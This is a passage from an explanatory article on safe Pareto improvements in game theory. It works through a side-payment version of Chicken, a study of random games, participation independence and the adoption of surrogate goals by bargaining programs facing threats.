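Players who act for themselves have a further difficulty. If two drivers playing Chicken arranged for crashes to be harmless, both would dare more often because they would know that a crash couldn't hurt them. Commissions can avoid this by following an instruction to treat a harmless clash as a war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by keeping the crash just as bad for the drivers and giving someone else the benefit of preventing it. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The drivers first commit to swerving in reality, whatever they write, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper. Finally, they make payments that reproduce the payoffs of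 the outcome on paper.

If both write "dare", each has to end up with −9, or −18 in total. Swerving has actually earned them 6 in total, so they have to give away 24. Before playing, they sell an outsider the right to receive this 24 and split the proceeds. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36 = 2/3 on average. Selling it at that price raises the drivers' average total from 5⅓ to 6, the highest possible. To keep the sale from changing how they play, the drivers make no other commitments before it and don't learn the price until afterwards, and the outsider can't influence them.

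Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common than under earlier methods. But it tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

### Why each side would join

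This last difficulty can bring back the original conflict. One country may accept only a lottery that reflects its chance of winning the war, while the other insists on even odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a player can accept whichever improvement the other side prefers and will often still gain, since almost any such improvement avoids the war.

A party may also refuse to join because it expects the other side to change its behaviour. If Bob's program paid only 30% of the time once the threats were harmless, Alice would lose about $49 on average by threatening to burn money, so she would keep using the button. She needs some assurance that the program will give in as often as it would have without the surrogate goal. Bob would also want to know that Alice won't raise her demand.

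The agenda calls one version of this requirement participation independence, where an agent demands the same whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter version compares the agent's demand with what it would have asked for if it had known all along that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% of a resource from everyone meets the first requirement, but it fails the stricter one if it would have asked for only 50% without the prospect of a harmless conflict. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter version is necessary.

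This is a reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other commitments about bargaining. If Bob fixes the program's demands first, he knows he will lose nothing if the negotiation fails. If the program instead chooses its demands after Bob gives it the surrogate goal, it will treat a carried-out threat as a loss when it chooses.

Oesterheld has identified another gap in the case for safe Pareto improvements. Bob does better with the surrogate goal than with the same program without one, but this doesn't show that he should use either, because he could have built a program that always refuses to give in. The surrogate goal makes his original way of responding to threats safer, but he still has to decide whether to respond that way.
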